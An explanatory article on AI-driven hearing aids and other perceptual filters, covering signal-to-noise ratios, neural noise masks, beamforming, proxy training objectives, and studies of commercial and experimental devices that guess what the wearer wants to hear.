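# AI that filters and rewrites what a person hears and sees

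## How a device comes to decide what its user hears and sees

A perceptual filter is a system that stands between a person and a scene and controls which parts of the scene reach the person, and in what form. Examples include hearing aids, noise-canceling headphones, live captions and camera-based assistants for blind people. *Self++* (2026), a paper on virtual and augmented reality, uses the same term for headsets that amplify, weaken or remove parts of what the wearer sees. Many perceptual filters now rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to do the sorting. They could serve a large number of people. Those with hearing loss alone number over 1.57 billion, according to *Hearing Smarter*, a review of AI in hearing devices by Hanegan, Andos and colleagues (2026).

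A woman with hearing aids is at a restaurant, listening to a friend across the table. Strangers at the next table are talking almost as loudly. At first her friend's voice is the signal and everything else is noise. Then a waiter comes up behind her with a question about the order, and for a few seconds her friend's voice is noise too. An alarm goes off in the next room, and it matters more than either voice unless it is only a kitchen timer. If the strangers mention someone she knows, she may want to hear them instead.

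A user's listening intent is what she wants to hear at a given moment, and it determines what counts as noise. *Noises on*, a review of how the brain handles noise, points out that one person's noise may be another's signal, and may become the same person's signal a moment later. *Hearing Aid Technology to Improve Speech Intelligibility in Noise* (Alexander, 2021) describes a diner and a waiter in a busy restaurant. The same sound reaches both, but the diner wants to hear the voice in front and the waiter needs to hear the whole room. Intent can also vary for one person in one place. *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound* (Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hearing aid user on a park bench near a playground, who may want to shut the children out in order to work, or may need to listen for one child in particular.

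Conventional hearing aids turn down sound from behind because they are designed on the assumption that the wearer faces whatever matters, as Daeglau, Getzmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interactive Communication*. This makes a waiter behind the wearer's chair harder to hear. Hearing aids can also filter out signals meant for the wearer. In *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) had people cross a virtual street in front of automated cars, some of which rang a bell to show that they were giving way. For 3 of the 11 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants, the hearing aids filtered out the bell as background noise, especially when the street was loud, though three people in a simulator make a small sample.

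### Decibels and signal-to-noise ratio

Engineers describe scenes like these in decibels (dB). A decibel value is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two sound powers. A sound with ten times the power of another is therefore 10 dB above it, and one with twice the power is about 3 dB above it. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the level of the wanted sound minus the level of the unwanted sound, so at 0 dB the two are equal.

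The hardest condition in *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* was speech at 65 dB in café noise at 61 dB. At this signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 4 dB, the speech had about 2.5 times the power of the noise. The researchers chose this ratio because earlier work had found it typical of noisy conversation among older adults with hearing loss. *The Acoustic Environments in Which Older Adults Wear Their Hearing Aids* reports that the SNR is usually near zero or negative once the noise passes about 75 dB.

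Somebody has to say which sound is wanted before anyone can calculate an SNR. Suppose the friend in the restaurant speaks at 65 dB and the strangers at 61 dB. The SNR is +4 dB while the wearer listens to the friend, but it becomes −4 dB if her attention moves to the strangers, even though the sound levels haven't changed.

### Sensor, model, output

In most perceptual filters, a sensor records the scene, a model processes the recording, and an output device delivers the result. In a hearing aid, microphones pick up the sound, a directional filter favors some directions, a noise-suppression stage cleans what remains, and a tiny loudspeaker plays it into the ear. According to Daeglau and colleagues, this whole process is typically limited to under 10 milliseconds and about one thousandth of a watt. In an assistant for blind people, a camera records the scene, a model turns the image into text,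 and a synthetic voice reads the text aloud.

Many hearing aids also contain a classifier that sorts the surroundings into types such as quiet speech or music and changes the other settings to match. Hayes (2021), a researcher at the hearing aid maker Unitron, writes that the classifier "quietly influences hearing aid performance". Hayes and two university colleagues played simulated scenes to five brands of hearing aid. According to Alexander's summary, the brands agreed closely on speech in quiet but diverged sharply as the scenes grew more complex. In a complex scene such as a restaurant, the choice of brand may therefore determine how much of the waiter's speech the wearer hears.

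The model can alter perception in three ways. It can reduce parts of the signal, as hearing aids do when they apply a mask, a set of gains that keeps some small pieces of the sound and suppresses others. It can regenerate the signal by producing new speech from a learned model of how speech sounds, using the recording as a guide. Or it can translate the scene into another form, such as captions or a spoken description. *UbiHearo* (2026), which surveyed 100 deaf and hard-of-hearing people before designing a phone assistant, concluded that users need both a label for a sound and guidance that fits the place, their activity and the position of the source. For example, a diner who is told that an alarm is sounding also needs to know whether to leave the restaurant.

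The device can make three kinds of error. An omission keeps something in the scene from reaching the user, an insertion gives the user something that was not there, and a substitution replaces one thing with another.

| Error | In sound | In vision |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A hearing aid suppresses the alarm along with the clatter of plates | A description of the table leaves out a lit candle |
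| Insertion | A caption appears while nobody is speaking | A description mentions a glass of water that is not on the table |
| Substitution | "Fifteen" reaches the user as "fifty" | An assistant reads a five-dollar bill as a fifty |

When a system only reduces sound, its errors are mostly omissions. It cannot add a sentence that nobody spoke, although a listener who misses a consonant may guess the wrong word. Systems that regenerate or translate speech can omit, insert or substitute words, and the insertions and substitutions may be perfectly fluent. Fluent output that the input does not support is called a hallucination. For example, some speech recognizers have transcribed whole sentences that nobody said.

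The standard measure of errors in text is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose the waiter tells the diner, in ten words, "The soup costs fifteen dollars and does not contain nuts", and the caption reads, "The soup costs fifty dollars and does contain nuts today." The caption has one substitution ("fifty"), one omission ("not") and one insertion ("today"), so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. The WER would be the same if the caption had dropped "and" instead of "not", although only the missing "not" would mislead a diner with a nut allergy about whether the soup contains nuts.

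### Training on a stand-in

The alignment problem in these devices is that what engineers train the system to do can differ from what the user would want. Developers can't specify what a wearer wants from one second to the next, so they train on something they can measure. For noise reduction, they usually take a recording of clean speech, mix in noise, and train a deep neural network (DNN, a many-layered model that learns from examples) to recover the clean recording. This training treats everything they mixed in as noise, so if the mix included an alarm, the network scores better for removing it. Developers train captioning and image-description models to produce the most plausible text for the input, which can still be false.

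The choice is visible in the mathematics. Sathyapriyan, Østergaard and colleagues (2025), in *Head-steered channel selection method for hearing aid applications using remote microphones*, write the sound at the hearing aid as a sum. Simplified, it is

y = s₁ + (s₂ + s₃ + …) + b

where s₁ is the target talker, the terms in brackets are all the other talkers, and b is background noise. They then group the brackets and b together as the total noise. At the restaurant table the friend is s₁, and the waiter goes in with the strangers and the plates. This is a sensible model for following one conversation. It has no term for a voice that the wearer does not want yet.

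A stand-in measure can fail even at predicting what it was designed to predict. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) examines PESQ, a formula that compares processed speech with the clean original and predicts how listeners would rate it on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers often build PESQ into the training objective. The researchers trained three versions of one speech enhancer, the first without PESQ, the second with a small weight on it, and the third with twice that weight. On recordings similar to the training data, the average PESQ score rose from 2.91 to 3.56 to 3.73. Twelve audio experts then compared pairs of outputs, without knowing which version produced each, and picked the better one. Their choices ranked the three versions in the opposite order, with estimated strengths of 0.534, 0.371 and 0.095. The paper connects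 this result with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The same study also measured how many words two speech recognizers got right on noisier, unfamiliar recordings. The better recognizer got about 91% right from the untreated sound, 86% after enhancement without PESQ, and 83% after enhancement with the heaviest weight on PESQ. The weaker recognizer improved a little with enhancement. Enhancement can therefore make speech seem cleaner while preserving less of what was said, though it doesn't always do so.

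These listeners were judging overall sound quality, which differs from what a diner wants. Even quality is hard to capture in a formula. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) crowdsourced comparisons of four enhancers and found that objective scores varied in how well they matched people's preferences. Tests with the intended users in their own surroundings are rare. Of the 46 studies that Hanegan and colleagues reviewed, 33 used databases or simulations to validate their models, and only one tested its model on hearing-impaired people in real-world conditions.

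### Whose intent enters

The wearer can change the volume, switch programs or adjust settings in an app, but other people have already made most of the decisions. The device maker has decided which sounds are worth amplifying, and Alexander observes that one developer's idea of the "right" sounds may differ from another's. For instance, *Proactive Hearing Assistants that Isolate Egocentric Conversations* (2025) defines the target as the wearer's own conversation and calls passive listening "a non-goal", so its system is not designed for a diner who wants to overhear the next table.

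A clinician can adapt the device to the person, within limits. Balling and colleagues, who work for the hearing aid maker Widex and its parent company, point out that makers design for an average user, but the amplification that individuals prefer varies by about 15 dB. To adjust the device, the wearer has to describe a listening experience and the clinician has to translate that description into settings. Both tasks are difficult, and they usually take place in a quiet clinic, which sounds very different from a restaurant.

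A device that depends on another company's general-purpose model is also subject to that company's rules. *ShadAR* (2026) describes augmented-reality software that changes what a wearer sees on request, and notes that such systems give platform operators a lot of power over what is permissible. *Do We Need Responsible XR?* (2025) predicts that the wishes of companies and governments will shape what augmented reality shows, along with the user's preferences. An employer or university that buys a captioning service may also control its settings for everyone in the room. Regulators set outer limits, such as how loud a device may be and what its maker may claim about it.

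A device may also amplify, transcribe or describe the voices of people who never agreed to it, such as strangers at the next table. *ShadAR* argues that bystanders as well as wearers should have control over which alterations are allowed. Bystanders' interests can conflict with the user's, and guessing better what the user wants will not resolve that conflict.

### Why users cannot easily correct the device

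Someone who dictates a message can read it before sending it, but users of perceptual filters often have no similar way to check the output. A hearing aid wearer can watch the speaker's lips, ask for a repeat or take the aid out. A blind person relying on an image description has much less to check it against. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) calls this "verification asymmetry".

The evidence suggests that users miss many errors. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind and low-vision people tried an object recognizer on common food items and caught only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts. According to research summarized in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), blind and low-vision people who believed a recognizer's answer were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. When a low-stakes description is wrong,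 users often blame their own photograph.

People improvise checks. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scans the barcode on a can, then checks whether the AI also describes beans. Another hangs up and calls a human volunteer when a document or money is involved. These checks work on insertions and substitutions, because the user has a claim to test. They miss omissions, since the diner who never heard the alarm has no reason to ask about it. In the street-crossing study, the researchers could ask participants about the bell afterwards, but nobody does that on a real street.

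This weakens the feedback makers receive, because users can report only the errors they notice. Asking users for their preferences helps with a different problem, choosing settings. Balling and colleagues describe a phone app in which the wearer compares pairs of settings while a learning algorithm searches 2,197 combinations in at most 24 comparisons. In two blind laboratory studies, participants rated the sound quality of their personalized settings above that of the standard ones, but there was no significant difference in speech clarity. Because both settings in a pair come from the same device, the wearer will not notice a sound missing from both. A bypass, a control that gives the user the unprocessed signal, lets a person with usable hearing partly compare the device's output with the original, but it does not help a blind person, who cannot inspect the original image.

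### Selecting and rendering

A device can fail by selecting the wrong thing or by rendering the right thing incorrectly. A hearing aid makes the first error if it clearly reproduces a conversation between strangers while the waiter is asking its user about allergies. It makes the second if it picks out the waiter but turns "fifteen" into "fifty". Correcting the first error requires better information about the user's intent, while the second requires a more accurate model.

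Most available numbers concern rendering. In a test of *ADCanvas* (2026), a tool that helps blind creators write audio descriptions for video, 4 of 68 answers (5.9%) to questions about the picture contained false information. The researchers note that this count does not measure how comprehensive the descriptions were. An accurate answer can still leave out what the user needed. Word error rate (WER) has a similar limitation, because someone must first decide whose words belong in the reference transcript.

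Selection is harder to test and, for hearing aids, harder to solve. Sathyapriyan and colleagues call finding the target talker among several "essentially ill-posed" without further information, such as the talker's location or the user's intention. Their method uses the direction of the wearer's head, which suits a talker in front of the wearer better than one behind. Other researchers have tried to detect from brain activity which talker the listener is attending to. *Closing the Loop on the Cocktail Party Effect* (Li and He, 2026) discusses a system that did so in real time and made speech easier to follow, but it relied on electrodes inside the skulls of neurosurgical patients and already had separate audio for each of the two talkers. Li and He judge that target selection "remains unresolved" for scenes with several plausible voices or a listener whose interest shifts between them.

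## Hearing aids that separate speech from noise with a neural network

All six major hearing aid brands launched new AI-powered devices in 2026, according to *Inside the AI Engines Powering 2026's Premium Hearing Aids* (Hamilton, 2026). Many of these devices use a deep neural network to separate speech from noise, which older methods did poorly. Conventional noise reduction with a single microphone makes listening more comfortable and less tiring, but Hanegan and colleagues note that it has not helped people understand more words. Neural networks have done so in the laboratory, with one research group reporting gains of roughly 46 to 65 percentage points for listeners with hearing loss.

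In an early version of the technology, a mobile device cleaned the sound and streamed it to the user's hearing aids (Diehl and colleagues, 2023). Users rated it more than 40% higher than ordinary hearing aid processing, according to *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition, Listening Effort* (Folkeard, Ashkanichenarlogh and colleagues, 2026). Phonak, a brand of the Swiss company Sonova, built on this work and put a network on its own chip inside a hearing aid, the Audéo Sphere.

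### From the microphones to the mask

A behind-the-ear hearing aid typically has two microphones about 1 cm apart, one in front of the other. Sound from behind reaches the rear microphone first and the front one about 29 millionths of a second later. If the device delays the rear signal by that much and subtracts it from the front signal, sound from directly behind cancels out. Swapping the microphones gives a second signal, in which sound from directly in front cancels out. Beamforming, which favors some directions over others, combines the two:

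output = (front-facing signal) − β × (rear-facing signal)

The device blocks sound from directly behind when β is 0, from the sides when β is 1, and from directions in between when β is between 0 and 1.

A conventional hearing aid subtracts some of its rear-facing signal, and it sets the amount, β, to make the output as quiet as possible (Marquardt, Xiao and colleagues at the hearing aid maker Starkey, *An Intelligent Directionality System for Hearing Aids Incorporating Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). This doesn't cancel the voice of a talker straight ahead, because the rear-facing signal contains none of it. But the method measures only power, so it will cancel a loud voice from the side as readily as a loud fan.

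After beamforming, the device cuts the sound into short overlapping slices and splits each slice into frequency bands (64 in the Audéo Sphere). Each combination of slice and band is a cell. The network predicts a gain for every cell, and the full set of gains is the mask. *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening* (Schroeer, Biehl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phonak's network has 4.5 million parameters and that the company trained it on 22 million sound samples. The network runs separately in each ear.

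One common recipe, the ideal ratio mask, sets the gain from the speech power S and the noise power N in the cell:

gain = √(S / (S + N))

A cell with speech power 1 and noise power 4 gets a gain of √(1/5) ≈ 0.45, which turns it down by about 7 dB. The SNR inside the cell doesn't change, because speech and noise shrink by the same factor. The overall SNR improves because the mask turns noisier cells down more. A second cell with speech power 4 and noise power 1, for example, gets a gain of √(4/5) ≈ 0.89, or −1 dB. Before processing, the two cells together hold 5 units of speech power and 5 of noise, an SNR of 0 dB. Afterwards they hold 3.4 units of speech and 1.6 of noise, an SNR of about +3.3 dB. The mask has also removed about a third of the speech power.

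Developers can calculate the ideal mask for the mixtures they train on because they know S and N. In a restaurant, the network has to estimate the mask from the mixture. Phonak's mask is complex-valued, so it can adjust the timing of the wave in each cell as well as its size.

The device then multiplies each cell by its gain and joins the cells back into a continuous sound, a step called resynthesis. According to Schroeer and colleagues, the Sphere also amplifies the remaining speech. The hearing aid then applies the rest of its processing, including amplification to compensate for the wearer's hearing loss.

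All of this has to happen within about 5 to 10 milliseconds. With a longer delay, wearers start to notice echoes and a change in the sound of their own voice, because some sound reaches the eardrum directly and the processed copy arrives late. The limit also constrains the frequency analysis, because separating two tones 125 Hz apart requires about 1/125 of a second of sound, or 8 ms, which would use up most of the time available.

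Many published models are too slow for a hearing aid. Of the 46 studies that Hanegan and colleagues reviewed, 10 described a model that was fast enough, 7 described one that would be fast enough under certain conditions, and half described one that was definitely too slow. Running the model on a phone adds delay, and one study in the review measured about 440 ms for the Bluetooth connection alone. Only two of the 46 studies ran their model inside the hearing device.

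### A second talker and an alarm

The mask formula works only after someone has decided which sounds count as S. In the example of the woman in the restaurant, a cell might contain her friend's voice at power 1, a stranger's voice at power 4, and no other sound. If the developers counted all speech as wanted, S is 5, N is 0 and the gain is 1, so both voices pass through unchanged and the stranger's is still four times as powerful as the friend's. If they counted only the friend's voice, the gain is 0.45 again. But to produce that second mask, the network would need a clue to which voice is the friend's, such as the pattern of turn-taking in the conversation.

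Separating voices can help even when the wearer wants to hear both. Hanegan and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which a network with an 8 ms delay separated competing talkers for 15 listeners with hearing loss. The benefit was about 37 points when they listened to one talker and about 13 points when they divided their attention.

In a time-frequency cell that contains an alarm but no speech, S is 0, so the gain is 0 and the alarm is removed. If someone is speaking in the same band at the same moment, part of the alarm passes through with the voice.

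Makers can keep the mask from silencing a sound completely by setting a floor, or minimum gain. With a floor of −12 dB (a gain of about 0.25), an 80 dB alarm would come through at 68 dB, still louder than a friend speaking at 65 dB. But the floor applies to everything the network classifies as noise, so the wearer also hears more of the clattering plates. A loose ear tip has a similar effect because it lets in unprocessed sound.

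A more selective option is to train the system to recognize alarms. Hanegan and colleagues describe a 2019 network that kept fire alarms and car horns while suppressing other noise. A 2020 smartphone system detected warning sounds, displayed a notice on the screen, and separated the sounds so that noise reduction would not suppress them. It added only about 5 ms of processing. These were research prototypes. *On the Use of Hearing Aid Algorithms in Industrial Noise* warns that in workplaces, where alarms and machine sounds matter for safety, digital noise reduction "may attenuate important environmental cues".

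### Testing the Audéo Sphere

Folkeard and colleagues, some of whom work for Sonova, tested the Sphere on 20 experienced hearing aid wearers aged 63 to 86 with mild to moderately severe hearing loss. Each participant sat among four loudspeakers and repeated sentences spoken by a woman at 70 dB. Her voice came from the front or the side, and the other three loudspeakers played noise. The noise was as loud as her voice, so the SNR was 0 dB. Half of the tests used steady noise with the same frequency content as speech, and half used babble from six people talking at once.

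The researchers compared four programs without telling participants which one was running:

- No processing, with a microphone setting that picks up sound from all directions
- A beamformer with conventional noise reduction
- The neural network alone
- A beamformer with the neural network

The beamformer with the network had the highest average score across all conditions, 14.5 points above no processing, 11.4 above the network alone and 7.6 above the beamformer with conventional noise reduction. These points are close to percentage points, but are corrected for scores bunching up near the top of the scale. Results differed greatly between conditions.

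| Voice from | Noise | Words recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Front | Babble | The two programs with a beamformer did about 25% better than the two without. The network made no significant difference in either pair. |
| Front | Steady | The beamformer with the network beat each of the other programs, by 11 to 20 points. |
| Side | Babble | The beamformer with the network beat the beamformer with conventional noise reduction by 12 points. No other difference was significant. |
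| Side | Steady | All four programs scored between 89% and 95%, with no significant differences. |

The condition in the first row is the most like a restaurant, and there the network alone did no better than switching everything off. Folkeard and colleagues suggest that the network may have picked up intelligible stretches of the babble and treated them as the target. A mask that keeps all speech would be expected to do this, but they had no moment-by-moment record of the network's behavior to confirm it. If so, the beamformer helps by turning down the voices at the sides and back before the network processes them.

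The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison between the two beamformer programs. The program with the network used a beamformer that works separately in each ear, while the other combined the microphones of both ears. The different beamformers may therefore account for part of the 12-point difference for a voice from the side. Both programs reflect how the product works, so the result is more useful for choosing a setting than for judging the network.

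Participants also rated how much effort they needed on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings were about one point lower with the beamformer and network than with no processing. In a study by Schroeer and colleagues, some of whom also work for Sonova, 24 hearing aid users listened to speech that was 2 dB quieter than the surrounding noise and reported less effort with the network on than with it off. The researchers also measured the activity of a muscle behind the ear that may become more active during difficult listening, but found no significant difference between the two settings.

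### What a low-noise score rewards

After each test, Folkeard and colleagues also asked participants how aware they had been of the background noise, on a scale from 1 ("not at all aware") to 7 ("extremely aware"), with lower scores counted as better. The beamformer with the network scored 0.91 points lower than no processing. With babble in the background, however, scores did not differ significantly between any of the programs.

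A hearing aid would get the lowest, and best, score on this scale if its wearer were aware of nothing except the target talker. That may be reasonable in a test booth, where participants had one voice to follow and nothing else worth hearing, so less awareness of the noise probably did mean less interference. In a restaurant, the same score could mean that the wearer has missed the waiter or an alarm. According to the paper, the researchers did not assess whether participants preferred to be less aware of the background. The paper recommends studying this in real-world situations.

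Real-world tests are rare: Hanegan and colleagues found only one with hearing-impaired listeners, and 20 of their 46 studies used no human listeners at all. They propose five stages for a new model:

1. Tests on databases or simulations
2. Laboratory tests with normal-hearing listeners
3. Laboratory tests with hearing-impaired listeners
4. Tests on the device itself, within its limits on delay, power and memory
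5. Tests with hearing-impaired listeners in everyday life

The order matters because a model that works well for people with normal hearing may help hearing-aid wearers less. Damage to the inner ear, for example, makes it harder to separate sounds of similar frequency, and amplification does not repair this.

The review probably undercounts the work behind commercial devices, because its search ended in August 2025 and it left out unpublished proprietary algorithms and company white papers. Phonak alone refers to more than 20 completed studies of the Sphere. Even so, wearers and clinicians have little independent evidence from daily life.

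### What wearers choose when they have a slider

In *Do Adolescent Hearing Aid Users Prefer Digital Noise Reduction to Be Activated?*, a study that Sonova funded, Picou, Branscome and colleagues (2026) let participants set the level of background noise to find out how much they wanted. The 15 participants, aged 10 to 17, wore Phonak Lumity hearing aids. The tested feature turns down noise from behind, beyond what the directional microphones already do. The study does not describe it as a neural network, so the results bear on preferences for noise reduction in general.

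In the laboratory, participants heard the same two sentences in cafeteria noise with the feature off, weak or strong, and picked the setting that made listening easier. Neither they nor the experimenter knew which setting was in use. Twelve of the 15 participants preferred the feature on, two preferred it off, and one had no preference. The feature made no difference to how well they recognized sentences.

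The participants then took the hearing aids home for a week and could adjust the feature with a phone app. The researchers scored the slider so that 57% or less meant off and 100% meant full strength. The average setting in the laboratory was 71% before the week at home and 78% after. The settings participants saved in noisy places at home averaged 60%, which was not significantly different from off.

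The study can't establish that real life made participants want to hear more of their surroundings. Four participants had no saved setting from home, and all four had preferred noise reduction in the laboratory. The places participants visited may have been quieter than the laboratory, and some participants may have left the slider where it was. Eight of the 15 used it no more than several times during the week. Most participants liked the slider, but they were about equally divided on whether they would use it in future.

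Picou and colleagues suggest turning the feature on by default and giving patients the app in case they prefer another setting. That makes sense if the laboratory preferences carry over to daily life, but this part of the study remains unexplained. The low use of the slider suggests that many wearers, at least in this age group, will keep whatever default they are given. In practice, the maker therefore still makes the decision for them, even when it offers a control.

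### Two answers to the question of context

The makers of the 2026 devices have different ideas about what the default should be. Laurel Christensen of the hearing aid maker GN told Hamilton that, when it comes to the companies' neural networks, "We're not all training them to do the same things". Oticon and Phonak, for example, differ clearly.

Oticon (2026) introduced its Reveal hearing aid in August with what it calls a "Dual AI system". One network, Speech AI, finds and enhances speech, and the other, Context AI, controls how much of the surrounding sound remains audible alongside it. Susanna Løve, the company's global director of commercial audiology, told Hamilton that some of what hearing aids used to treat as noise is "useful context for the brain". Thomas Behrens, who leads its audiology research, gave the hearing aid site HearingTracker the example of a person talking in a bowling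 alley, who ignores the sound of popcorn being made until somebody mentions popcorn. The person can then pick out the sound only if the hearing aid hasn't removed it.

Context AI can still turn sounds down by up to 12 dB when it classes them as disturbing or when the balance needs correcting. This maximum applies to the most expensive of four versions, and the two networks provide less help in the cheaper ones.

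Oticon also holds that the right balance between speech and context is "constantly changing in real time" and differs from person to person. If so, the device has to estimate that balance. Reveal uses motion sensors as well as sound, according to HearingTracker's review. It narrows its focus when the wearer stands still to talk to one person and broadens it when she turns her head between several people. These are reasonable clues, but a wearer who keeps still while her friend talks may also be listening for the waiter.

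Phonak's current model, the Audéo Eon Sphere, puts more weight on speech. It has an updated version of the network that Folkeard and colleagues tested, and a separate system, AutoSense, decides when to turn the network on. AutoSense analyzes the surroundings 700 times a second, and Christine Jones of Sonova told Hamilton that it constantly monitors "what is your most likely listening intent in this scene". In an earlier study of the system, Phonak described its priority as "placing communication at the forefront of the design goals".

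Estimating a listener's intent can amount to setting noise thresholds, as the latest change to AutoSense shows. In *AutoSense OS AI 8.0 provides a more natural listening experience* (2026), Preuss and Müller of Phonak explain that the previous version used a single noise threshold to turn the Speech in Loud Noise program on and off. When the noise in a restaurant hovered around that threshold, the program could keep switching. The new version turns the program off at a lower noise level than it turns it on. Suppose it turns the program on at 70 dB and off at 66 dB. If the noise rises to 71 dB and then drops to 68 dB, the new version would keep the program on, while the old version, with a single threshold of 70 dB, would turn it off.

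To test the change, the company recorded a 30-minute lunch conversation at its headquarters and played it through both versions. The new version stayed in the program throughout, with about 20% more activation than the old one. Preuss and Müller present this as an improvement, and it very likely is for someone who talks to the same colleagues the whole time. But the test measured how long the program ran, and only the choice of recording reflected the wearer's intent. The new version would also keep the program on longer for a diner who wants to hear the room during a lull.

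### Who can change the setting, and who knows that it changed

In both systems, the maker sets defaults that the clinician can change. A slider in Phonak's fitting software sets how loud a place must be before the Speech in Loud Noise program starts. Preuss and Müller explain that some people want the program in moderately loud places and others only in extremely loud ones. Reveal has three settings for how widely it picks up voices: Front, Wide (the default) and Full. Oticon also offers clinicians a short test of how well a person hears in noise. Behrens says that the test changes the recommended settings for about half of the people who take it, and that some of them need less help than the standard prescription would give.

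Wearers can change settings with an app and a button. In the Lumity app that Picou and colleagues used, moving the slider all the way to the left made the microphones pick up sound equally from every direction, which is close to a bypass. A clinician can also store extra programs on the device, which is how Folkeard and colleagues created their "no processing" program. A wearer with a similar program could use it to check what the automatic setting was removing.

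She would first need a reason to check. Phonak describes automatic switching in the previous version, *AutoSense OS 7.0*, as "removing the need for manual user adjustments". Neither that description nor the document by Preuss and Müller mentions a tone or message telling the wearer when the program changes. Some people will notice the background noise drop, but others may think the room has become quieter, particularly if the change is gradual. HearingTracker reports that AutoSense blends several features according to the situation, so there may be no single moment when the sound obviously changes.

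### Alarms, music and voices from behind

Most tests so far have measured how well people understood a voice that the researchers had chosen. Few independent tests seem to have examined what these hearing aids do to other sounds. HearAdvisor, a laboratory that shares some of its leadership with HearingTracker, tested Reveal's everyday automatic program and found strong speech performance in quiet and in noise. The test used an ear tip that sealed the ear fairly tightly, and the published results cover speech and whistling but not alarms or music.

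Marquardt and colleagues at the hearing aid maker Starkey use a neural network to choose β, the number that steers the beamformer. For each training scene, they defined which sounds were the target and which were interference, then tried the possible values of β and kept the one that gave the highest SNR. A second network estimates whether anyone is speaking. If it detects no conversation, the hearing aid stops maximizing the SNR and switches to a pattern that lets in more of the surrounding sound.

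In one experiment, 13 wearers listened to a talker in front while another person spoke loudly from behind. With the new system, they could follow the target at a signal-to-noise ratio 4.7 dB lower than with microphones that pick up sound from all directions. In a separate study, the setting for awareness of surroundings let listeners detect speech from behind and to one side at a level 2.42 dB lower than the older system did. It also made environmental sounds easier to hear in three of four conditions. The hearing aid therefore has to recognize whether the situation calls for suppressing a voice from behind, as in the first experiment, or making it easier to hear, as in the second. This is difficult when, for example, a waiter speaks up from behind while the wearer is already in a conversation.

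In a Phonak test, Ulloa Sanchez, Kepp and colleagues (2026, *Phonak Audéo EON Sphere outperforms four other hearing aids*) played a target voice to a mannequin with microphones in its ears, from five directions between straight ahead and directly behind. The improvement in SNR from the network stayed within 1 dB of its average in every direction, which supports the idea that the network itself works no better for voices from the front. However, the researchers fixed the microphone settings for each direction. In daily use the beamformer adjusts itself and may turn down a voice from behind before the sound reaches the network.

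The background recordings came from a café, a dinner party and a food court, and the babble of other guests counted as noise. When the voice came from the front, the complete program improved the SNR by 9.7 dB at its default strength and 10.5 dB at its maximum, compared with microphones that pick up sound from all directions. The test included no alarms or target music. A speech mask could plausibly keep a singer's voice and reduce the band's sound, but these measurements can't show whether it does.

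A laboratory can measure separately how a hearing aid processes a target voice and the noise around it. It plays the two together, then plays them again with the noise waveform inverted, and records the hearing aid's output each time. Adding the two recordings cancels the noise and leaves the processed target, while subtracting one from the other leaves the processed noise. Replacing the target voice with a smoke alarm or a piano would show how much of that sound, in decibels, reaches the wearer.

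## A hearing assistant that guesses whom the wearer wants to hear

To pick out one voice among several, a hearing aid needs evidence of whose voice its wearer wants to hear. Guilin Hu, Malek Itani, Tuochao Chen and Shyamnath Gollakota of the University of Washington looked for this evidence in the rhythm of conversation. Their paper *Proactive Hearing Assistants that Isolate Egocentric Conversations*, presented in November 2025, describes an experimental assistant that works out who is talking with the wearer and suppresses everyone else. Itani and Gollakota also hold positions at the company Hearvana AI.

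The group's earlier headphones required the wearer to select a talker or a distance, but the new assistant works without commands. Hu calls it "something that infers human intent noninvasively and automatically" in an announcement by the University of Washington (2025). The prototype is a pair of ordinary noise-canceling headphones with a microphone at each ear.

People in one conversation usually speak one at a time, and the assistant uses this pattern to guess whom the wearer wants to hear. When the woman in the restaurant finishes a sentence, her friend starts soon afterwards, and when she speaks again, her friend stops. The strangers have no reason to time their speech around hers, so they often talk over her. A small neural network picks out her own voice, which is usually the loudest in the recording because her mouth is closest to the microphones. Once she has spoken for a few seconds,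 the assistant looks for voices that alternate with hers.

### A slow model and a fast one

The assistant has to use minutes of past conversation while delivering sound almost immediately. Models with a long memory typically use self-attention, which compares each piece of a recording with the other pieces, so the computation grows with the square of the number of pieces. A minute of sound divided into 12.5-millisecond pieces has 4,800 pieces and about 23 million pairs, compared with 60 pieces and 3,600 pairs if each piece lasts a second.

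The researchers therefore divided the job between two models. The slow model runs once a second, using the sound around the wearer and her isolated voice to produce an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the conversation so far. The fast model runs every 12.5 ms and uses the latest embedding to decide which voices to keep in the current piece of sound. Since the embedding comes from earlier sound, the slow model can run on a phone without delaying the audio. In a speed test, the fast model took 8.9 ms to process each piece on a small computer board, and the slow model took 41.3 ms to process each second of sound on an Apple M2 chip.

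A 12.5 ms piece is already longer than the total delay most hearing aids allow. Noise-canceling headphones may tolerate more delay because they block much of the direct sound, but the design would need to be faster to go into a hearing aid.

Both models receive a single channel of sound, without the differences between the two ears' signals that indicate direction. The researchers did this partly to make the models rely on timing. Unlike a directional microphone, this design does not require the wearer to face the person she wants to hear.

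### How the researchers score a guess

The main measure is the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR). It compares the device's output, ŝ, with a clean recording of the target voice, s:

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀ ( ‖αs‖² / ‖ŝ − αs‖² )

The number α scales the clean recording to match the output as closely as possible. Whatever remains after subtracting this scaled copy from the output, including other people's voices, counts as distortion. Turning the whole output up or down does not affect the score.

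SI-SDR improvement is the SI-SDR of the output minus that of the unprocessed mixture. If the friend and a stranger are equally loud, the mixture scores about 0 dB. A device that leaves the friend's voice intact and cuts the stranger's power to a tenth would raise the score by 10 dB.

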